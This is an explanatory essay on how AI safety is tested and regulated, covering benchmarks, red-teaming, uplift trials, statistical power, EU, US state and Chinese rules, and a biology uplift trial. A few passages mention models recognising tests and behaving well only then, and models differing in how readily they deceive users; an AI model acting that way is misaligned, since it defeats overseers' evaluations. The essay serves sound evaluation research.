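# Evidence standards for AI safety testing: randomised trials, standardised tests and developers' own evaluations

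## What counts as evidence that an AI system is safe?

A safety evaluation is a test or study meant to inform a judgement about the harm an AI system could do. Developers of the most capable systems run such evaluations before they release a new model and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. The EU AI Act now requires evaluations of the most advanced models, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report theirs publicly, and several companies have tied their own risk thresholds to test results, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial).

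When a release or a legal duty depends on a test result, people argue about which kind of test should count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards standardised approaches, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It also reports that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Other researchers think the field relies too heavily on tests without human participants and want more experiments on what people can do with a model's help.

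### Design, procedure and tester

People who argue about AI testing tend to treat three separate choices as one: which study design to use, how much of the procedure to fix in advance, and who runs the test.

A study design sets out what a study compares, on whom or what, and how it measures the outcome. Four designs matter most here. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on a model without human participants. Open-ended testing has no fixed task list. Its best-known form is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. A human uplift study measures how far access to an AI system changes what people can do. It is usually a randomised trial, which assigns participants at random to a group with the system or a group without it, called the control arm. Observation after release means studying what real users do with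 the model and what happens as a result.

Tests also differ in how much is fixed in advance. In a standardised test, different developers use the same tasks, procedure or scoring. Benchmarks are well suited to standardisation, but randomised trials need not be standardised. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the leading companies have all promised to track how far their models help people do harm, but measure it with incompatible tasks and criteria. Researchers can also fix a single study in advance, even if nobody else uses the same procedure, by pre-registering it, which means recording their hypotheses, the outcomes they will measure and their planned analysis before they see the data.

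Tests also differ in who runs them. In developer-run testing, a company designs, runs and reports on the evaluation of its own model; in third-party evaluation, an outside body does this. Either can use any of the four designs, so "randomised", "standardised" and "independent" describe different properties, and a company's randomised trial of its own model can be more rigorous than an outside group's. Developers do start with more information, because they know what data went into the model and how it performed on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information is not disclosed.

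### One question, four designs

Much safety testing is about whether a model helps a novice do something dangerous. In biology, for example, the worry is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through laboratory work that leads to a weapon.

A benchmark tests the model's knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses only the 107 questions that need no image and gives the experts' accuracy on them as 21.1%. Evaluators can compare a model's score with this human reference and easily repeat the test on the next model. The score doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, who ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices in 2025, point out in *Measuring Mid-2025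 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that experts write such questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the work by hand.

Having people judge a model's answers does not test whether a novice could use them. In an evaluation described by Vaccaro and colleagues, Google had specialists assess its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but nobody tried to use the answers.

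Red-teaming tests whether a determined person can get dangerous material out of a model at all. Because testers adapt as they go, they can find problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. But the exercise typically stops once the model produces harmful text. It rarely includes a comparison with what the same person could have found through a search engine, so it rarely shows how much the model contributed. If testers find nothing, that may be due to their limited skill, time or access as much as to the model's safety.

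A human uplift study tests how much a model helps novices. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning sign in itself. This design comes closer to the original question than any other, but it still addresses only a narrow version of it. Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, and for ethical reasons they substitute a safe task for the dangerous one. They also have to choose which pathway to test. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed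 by Paskov and colleagues said that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways the study did not test.

Observation after release covers real users with real motives, and it can catch problems that earlier tests missed. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Without a control arm, though, usage logs can show that AI use and an outcome are correlated, but not that one caused the other. For weapons, the bigger problem is that the evidence arrives after the harm, and the few people who would attempt such harm have strong reasons to hide it.

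The four methods could give different results for the same model. It might outscore virologists on a test, give a skilled red-teamer a dangerous protocol, provide novices with no measurable help in a laboratory, and show no trace of misuse in its logs. These results would be consistent because each method addresses a different question. Anyone who cites only one result as "the" safety evidence is choosing one of those questions and leaving out the others.

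### Validity and power

Researchers have standard names for the ways in which a result can fail to support the claim somebody builds on it.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users say it measures. A set of expert-level virology questions has poor construct validity if a company presents the score as a measure of what beginners could do in a laboratory.

A study has internal validity if its result is correct for the setting where it took place. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot at home, the trial will understate what the chatbot adds.

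A result has external validity if it also holds for other people, settings, models and times. Results from a trial of undergraduates using mid-2025 models may not accurately predict results for trained chemists using late-2026 models.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial's power to detect a doubling of the odds of success was only about 36%, because so few participants finished the main sequence of tasks.

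Statistical power matters for benchmarks as well as for studies with human participants. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100. The chance that *n* independent prompts produce no harmful answers is 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Finding no harmful answers in 299 prompts is therefore decent evidence that the harm rate is below 1%, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a benchmark of 520 prompts will find no harmful answers about 59% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs roughly 300,000 prompts to reach the same 5% standard.

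Kaur, who works in the research lab of the security company APIsec, concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. This conclusion assumes that the prompts are approximately independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not three hundred independent trials, and a model that recognises the test can pass every prompt by following a single policy of good behaviour. No number of clean runs can show that a model is unable to produce a harmful output, although one reproduced failure is enough to show that it can.

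### The two errors

People who use a test to make a decision may wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe or that a safe system is dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by designers of cybersecurity evaluations at the company Pattern Labs, explains that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a release that should not have happened. It adds that an overly strict test needlessly holds back a useful model and reduces trust, so people may ignore a later warning that is correct.

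False alarms and misses do different amounts of harm, and to different people. A company that delays a harmless model loses revenue but can release it later, whereas it cannot recall copies of a dangerous model it has published for anyone to download. The developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while much of the harm from a miss falls on third parties. Bengio and colleagues list this harm to third parties among the market failures that weaken the incentive to invest in safety.

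The usual significance test is poorly suited to showing that an AI system is safe, because it assumes that a treatment has no effect unless there is strong evidence otherwise. In a drug trial, that convention protects patients from useless drugs. In a human uplift study, "no effect" is the reassuring result, so the same convention means presuming that the model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want uplift studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data confine the effect within limits set beforehand. A failure to find uplift is evidence of safety only if the data also rule out uplift above a stated size.

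*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for such trials, puts more weight on avoiding false positives. It calls for a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims instead of the customary 0.05, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. The stricter threshold also makes studies more likely to miss real effects. By the paper's estimate, a study with 30 people per group has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect. That figure fits the 0.005 threshold; at 0.05 the chance would be about one in three. Larger samples can reduce both false positives and misses, but by the standard formula, a 95% chance of detecting the same effect requires about 250 people per group at the stricter threshold, compared with about 160 at the customary one.

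The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that AI raises office productivity, but it seems wrong for a question about weapons, where missing a real effect does more harm than a false alarm. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to start with the decision that the test will inform, and the choice of threshold illustrates why.

### Ranking designs and writing rules

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how much trust their results deserve. Medicine ranks randomised trials above observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not. Patients who take a drug may be younger, richer or healthier than those who don't, and the effects of those differences can be mistaken for effects of the drug. Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, which evens out such differences on average, including the ones nobody measured.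 Paskov and colleagues call the randomised trial medicine's gold standard for establishing cause and effect. Studies of AI face the same problem. Early adopters in a workplace tend to be more skilled already, so a simple comparison of users with non-users overstates the tool's benefit.

That argument is strong, but it concerns internal validity and applies only to questions about whether something changes an outcome. A single success by a red-teamer settles the question "Can anyone get this model to write working attack code?", and randomising participants would add nothing. Even when the question is causal, a well-run trial can measure the wrong outcome and produce what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

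Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies can turn views like these into three kinds of rule. The first requires a particular design. For example, a regulator might bar developers from releasing a model above a certain capability without a randomised trial on novices. The second ranks designs, for instance by telling officials to give a trial more weight than a benchmark when the two disagree. Both kinds are design mandates. The third sets quality criteria for any design without prescribing one. It might require evaluators to state beforehand what result would count as dangerous, show that the study had the power to find it, and report enough for an outsider to check the work. Gekker and colleagues offer one such criterion when they insist that experts agree on capability thresholds while designing a test, rather than argue about them once the results are in.

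Requiring a particular study design makes results easier to compare and harder to dodge, but testers with limited money will neglect whatever that design cannot test. Ranking designs is less strict, though developers who know which evidence officials prefer will tend to produce that evidence. Quality criteria allow any design, so a developer can choose the one that makes its system look best. *Principles and Guidelines*, whose criteria apply only to trials, also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following them improves research. So does requiring or preferring a particular study design, such as a randomised trial or a standardised test, improve the evidence about AI safety, or does it narrow what people test?

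## Which kinds of test do current rules require or prefer?

As of autumn 2026, none of the main AI rules in the EU, China, California, New York or Illinois requires a randomised trial. They also don't rank study designs, so officials get no guidance on which result to believe when a benchmark and a trial disagree. Their testing requirements vary widely. A Chinese standard sets the size of a question bank and the pass rate. The EU's code for the most capable models requires some open-ended testing and applies quality criteria to the rest. The American state laws mostly let developers choose their tests but require them to publish an account of what they did.

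### The AI Act's testing duty

The EU AI Act places its strictest testing duty on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". For now, that means models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Article 55(1) requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by Georgetown University's CSET (2025).

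Article 55(1)(a) requires developers' evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing.

The phrase about protocols leaves room for methods other than standardised tests, since a randomised trial can follow a standardised protocol just as a benchmark can. The only method the clause names is adversarial testing, which is among the hardest to standardise. The Act does not specify which protocols qualify.

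The European Commission tried to fill this gap with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, explains that developers may show they comply with the Act in other ways. According to the overview, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. CSET reported at the time that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the Code and that Meta had refused to sign it. Meta must still comply with the Act.

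### What the Code requires of a test

The Code's safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with testing in Measure 3.2. Signatories must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, using methods appropriate to the model and the risk. The measure then lists eight examples:

- question-and-answer sets
- task-based evaluations
- benchmarks
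- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- human uplift studies
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it
- simulations
- proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests that would involve classified material

These are only examples, and their order carries no weight. Human uplift studies are on the list, but the chapter never mentions random assignment.

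By contrast, the Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities and unplanned emergent properties. A developer that ran only benchmarks, however good, would therefore not meet the Code's requirements. This is a mild design mandate, and an unusual one because it requires developers to look beyond any fixed list of tests.

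For everything else, the Code relies on quality criteria. Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer might show internal validity by using large enough samples, reporting statistical power, controlling for confounding variables, keeping test questions out of the training data, or repeating the evaluation under different conditions. It might show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. It might support reproducibility by having the work peer reviewed, having an outside group repeat it, or giving data and code to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

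A benchmark and a randomised trial can both meet these criteria, though a trial controls better for confounding and a benchmark is much easier to reproduce. The Code does not specify how far strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Its definition of external validity seems written for benchmarks, because it covers whether results predict the *model's* behaviour outside the test but not whether the participants in an uplift study resemble real attackers.

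The Code seems to treat the Act's "standardised protocols and tools" as one way to achieve quality. Its glossary lists technical evaluation standards and tools among the ways to show reproducibility, alongside peer review and independent replication. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. That suggests they do not think the Act confines developers to fixed tests.

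The Code could still push developers towards a particular design through the words "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. If researchers came to agree that only an uplift trial can properly assess help with biological weapons, the AI Office could argue, without any change to the Code's text, that a signatory without one had fallen behind the state of the art. A developer could reply that the chapter's opening principles favour alternative means that achieve equal or better safety, but neither side would have an easy case.

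Other provisions affect which test designs are practical. Evaluators must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, so a quick set of prompts is not enough if the model refuses most of them. Evaluators must also have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. That is reasonable for a benchmark or a round of red-teaming, but hardly enough to recruit novices and run a laboratory trial. A developer that plans its release around the 20 days will probably not choose a trial.

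Developers must give the AI Office all the results that matter for understanding a systemic risk. They must also explain how they ran and scored each test and how the scores compare with any human baselines. For each relevant evaluation, they must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples won't reveal a rare failure, but the AI Office can request more.

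### Where a benchmark score changes the rules

The Code gives a particular test design legal weight in only one place. Under Appendix 2.2, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. The developer then needs no independent external evaluators for the risk in question, and need not give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also stop sending six-monthly updates to the AI Office.

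To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

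Requiring benchmarks here is a sensible way to save effort. If a model already on the market could not help a novice build a weapon, a weaker one is unlikely to, and repeating the full set of tests would take up the time of scarce evaluators. The exemption is harder to defend for risks that depend on what a model tends to do, because two models with identical scores may differ in how readily they deceive their users. The Code denies the exemption to models with *known* differences of this kind, but the exemption also removes some of the testing that might have found unknown ones.

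The reference model may itself have limited safety evidence, because a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The developer must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This weakness matters less as models improve, because new flagship models will outscore the old references and so will not qualify for the exemption.

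Benchmarks also have an advantage between releases. The Code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points during a model's life, gives automated tests as the example, and exempts these evaluations from the rigour requirements of Appendix 3. Their results can trigger a fuller assessment, but if an automated test misses a new capability, that assessment may never happen.

### Who has to run the tests

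Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the developer's own teams. They must meet the same standards of rigour as the internal teams and have the same freedom to choose a design. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also needs expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluation and suitable information security.

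Apart from the exemption for similarly safe models, the Code lets a developer go ahead without external evaluators only if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why the exception applied. In a field with few qualified evaluators this could happen often, and the Code sets no figure for how much extra caution is then needed.

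External evaluators must receive adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, that access includes the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. This protects both the evaluators and their tests, since a developer that collected the questions could train its next model on them.

### Harmonised standards

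Harmonised standards could still make the system more prescriptive. Recognised European bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, draft these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting it complies with the corresponding part of the law, unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this presumption as unique to harmonised standards. CSET attributed the same benefit to the Code of Practice, but the Commission is the better authority on its own rules.

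Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but doing so is usually the cheapest and legally safest way to comply. If such a standard specified one benchmark for biological risk, most developers would run that benchmark and have little legal reason to do more. Developers have less reason to follow the Code because it offers weaker legal protection.

No European standards body has written a harmonised standard of this kind for general-purpose models. Article 40 of the Act allows for one (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission had put off the work to see first how the Code performed. Companies might have no such standards until at least 2030, though the Act will require standardised protocols in the meantime.

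The standards now in progress concern "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC adopted one on quality management, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers how a company organises its work and does not specify which tests to run.

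In a white paper on the technical side of European AI standards, Galisai (2026) argues that AI is hard to standardise partly because evaluation practices are immature and a model may respond differently to the same input. Galisai proposes general standards for processes and for the form evidence should take, leaving specific thresholds to individual sectors. A general standard would then look more like a set of quality criteria than a design mandate.

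### California

US federal measures are voluntary so far. They include the White House Accord of September 2026 and draft guidance on benchmarks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The binding rules for frontier developers come from the states.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and their approach to using third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were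 involved.

None of these provisions names a study design. The developer chooses the threshold, the test and the tester. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but developers can standardise their reporting and still use entirely different tests.

Some kinds of test nevertheless fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk better than others. The risk must be that the model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars of damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer that wants to rely on this exclusion has to compare the model's output with what people could find elsewhere, which a benchmark score doesn't do. The law does not require an uplift trial,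 and a careful search of public sources might be enough.

SB 53 can also turn a developer's choice of test design into a legal obligation. Large developers must comply with the framework they publish and may not make materially misleading statements about their compliance. A company that promised a randomised trial in its framework could break the law by skipping it, though it could drop the promise by amending the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer to promise "appropriate evaluations" without naming a method.

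According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law dropped the requirement.

In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, both about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate as competent to assess AI risks. A state agency must write the application rules by 1 January 2028. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires each applicant to propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, so two designated organisations could assess the same model with quite different test designs. These differences might narrow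 over time, because the agency can judge an applicant's methods when deciding whether to designate it and must convene working groups to identify standards.

Nobody has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The law does offer a modest incentive, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under one of the standards identified through this process counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

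AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only people on a state register may offer or conduct the AI audits the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid financial and employment ties that would impair their independence, and must sign a statement that they carried out the audit according to the law. The digest mentions no required study design.

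### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. It requires large developers to adopt a published safety framework, but does not appear to specify a study design. It does not require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

Illinois has gone further by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first falls under the law if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as substantially modelled on those of California and New York. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, uses California's thresholds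 of 50 people or a billion dollars.

An auditor could complete the audit without running the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the auditor's duties: evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls and governance, identify material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. If a developer's framework promised a weak benchmark and the developer ran it faithfully, the audit might well find no problems.

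The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the duty more broadly in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which describes audits that examine the models' risks and the measures taken against them. Cooley's list is more specific and suggests a compliance audit, but auditors may have some room to question the tests themselves. That will depend largely on how they interpret the law's standard for their work, "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditors, auditors of AI safety tests have very few detailed standards for applying that phrase. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report.

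### China's prescribed test

China comes closest to prescribing a fixed test. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The figures here come from the 2024 document, and the later standard may differ in places.

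TC260-003 lists 31 risks, most of them about content: political material that the state forbids, discrimination, commercial violations, and infringements of other people's rights. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

Evaluators use two smaller question banks to test refusals. One has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the other has at least 500 it should answer. Evaluators draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

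For this test, the document fixes the number of questions, the topics and the pass rates, but providers write their own questions and may run the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. Two companies could therefore both report 93% on questions of very different difficulty.

The pass rate also limits what the test can find. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions in the bank. In a random draw of 1,000 questions, it would give about 80 bad answers, below the permitted 100, and would pass about 99 times out of 100. That threshold may be tolerable for rude or biased replies, but it would be useless as a limit on help with weapons, where a single accurate answer could be enough.

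The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies as a statute would. In practice, it has more force than "recommended" suggests. Providers of public generative AI services have to register with the authorities, and under TC260-003 they were to assess themselves against its requirements before applying and submit the results with their application.

| Rule | Study design named | Designs ranked? | Who tests or checks | Binding? |
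|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Adversarial testing, under unspecified "standardised protocols and tools" | No | Developer | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Open-ended testing required; eight other methods given as examples; benchmarks help decide exemptions | No | Developer and independent external evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign |
| California SB 53 | None | No | Developer, which must disclose any third-party role | Yes |
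| California SB 813 | None; verifiers propose their own methods | No | State-designated verifiers, if a company hires them | No duty to hire one |
| California AB 1405 | None in the official digest | No | Registered auditors | On auditors, from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently none | No | Developer | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | None apparent | No | Developer; an independent auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Yes |
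| China, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Question-bank test with set sizes and pass rates (2024 figures) | No; one test prescribed | Provider or a body it hires | Recommended standard, used in compulsory registration |

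## What have randomised trials of AI shown that other tests did not?

None of these rules requires a randomised trial, and researchers have run few on dangerous capabilities. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public one in a physical laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for Active Site, a non-profit that studies how AI affects biological work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that used harmless stand-ins and together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

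### The logic of random assignment

Every participant has two possible results: how they would do with a language model, Y(1), and how they would do without one, Y(0). The effect of the model on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both results for the same person. Researchers can only compare a group with the model (M) and a control group (C). With E standing for an average, the gap between the groups breaks down like this:

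E[Y(1) | M] − E[Y(0) | C] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M] + (E[Y(0) | M] − E[Y(0) | C])

The first term on the right is the model's average effect on the people who had it. The part in brackets is the difference between how the two groups would have done if neither had the model. If participants choose their own group, that difference can be large. In the Active Site trial, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. If the better reasoners had all chosen the chatbots, the chatbots would have looked useful even if they had no effect.

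Random assignment makes the bracketed difference zero on average. An independent statistician assigned Active Site's participants using a public source of random numbers, so the staff could not choose who went into each group. In a single trial, chance still leaves some imbalance. Twelve people in the model group had a bachelor's degree, compared with three in the control group, although the two groups had similar biology experience. Significance tests and confidence intervals allow for such chance differences.

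Much of the trial's design was also meant to keep the comparison valid after participants were assigned to groups. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Four of the 76 control participants still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. Another 25 people across both groups dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their assigned groups and counted them as not finishing, because after removing them, the groups would no longer have been determined by chance alone.

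The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from, but participants knew their own group because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began and the full analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended but before they saw the group assignments.

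### What the novices achieved

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the model group and five in the control group did so. The table shows this result and those for each task. The rates for the four tasks other than cell culture were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report. The P value is the probability that the model group would do at least this well relative to the control group if the models made no difference.

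| Outcome | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | P value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |

So few people finished that the main result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

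The cell culture task provides the best evidence that the models helped. The model group led by 13.6 percentage points and succeeded about six days sooner on average. The P value of 0.059 is just above the customary threshold of 0.05, but it comes from a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks. If the models had no effect on any of the five tasks, and the tasks were independent, at least one P value this low would occur roughly a quarter of the time.

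Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was larger (79.7% versus 62.5%, P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because the models may have influenced who kept attending.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to language models raised success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model treats the tasks as related, so a lead in one raises the estimate for the others. As a result, the estimated ratio for the three core tasks together is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. These estimates are less trustworthy if help with cell culture is a poor guide to help with cloning. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part for safety, because it suggests that language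 models did not triple novices' success on a typical task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes, with some confidence, that there was no large effect.

The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the other group reached every step except the final step of cloning. These 21 results aren't independent, because someone who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. Still, the models seem to have helped more people get started. The trial lasted eight weeks, so it can't show whether that head start would have led to more finished work given more time.

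### What benchmarks and experts had suggested

Benchmark results had been more alarming. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial. The benchmark result did not show how much the model would help beginners.

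*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 forecasters, most of whom guessed too high. Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, were closest, at 8% and 16%. The forecaster groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but every group expected the models to help much more than they did. The trial's designers also expected too much, having planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

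The forecasters therefore misjudged both the models and the novices. A benchmark could not have corrected their mistake about the novices, because it does not test novices.

The result changed the forecasters' opinions about the wider danger only modestly. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the outcome, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. That seems a reasonable response to one trial of mid-2025 models, since much better models would be available by 2028.

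### Why another study found much larger gains

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Active Site's participants used some of the same models.

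The headline figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with the odds in the control condition. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. The 3.5 is the better figure to compare with Active Site's 1.4, because both are ratios of success rates. It is still above the top of Active Site's interval, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

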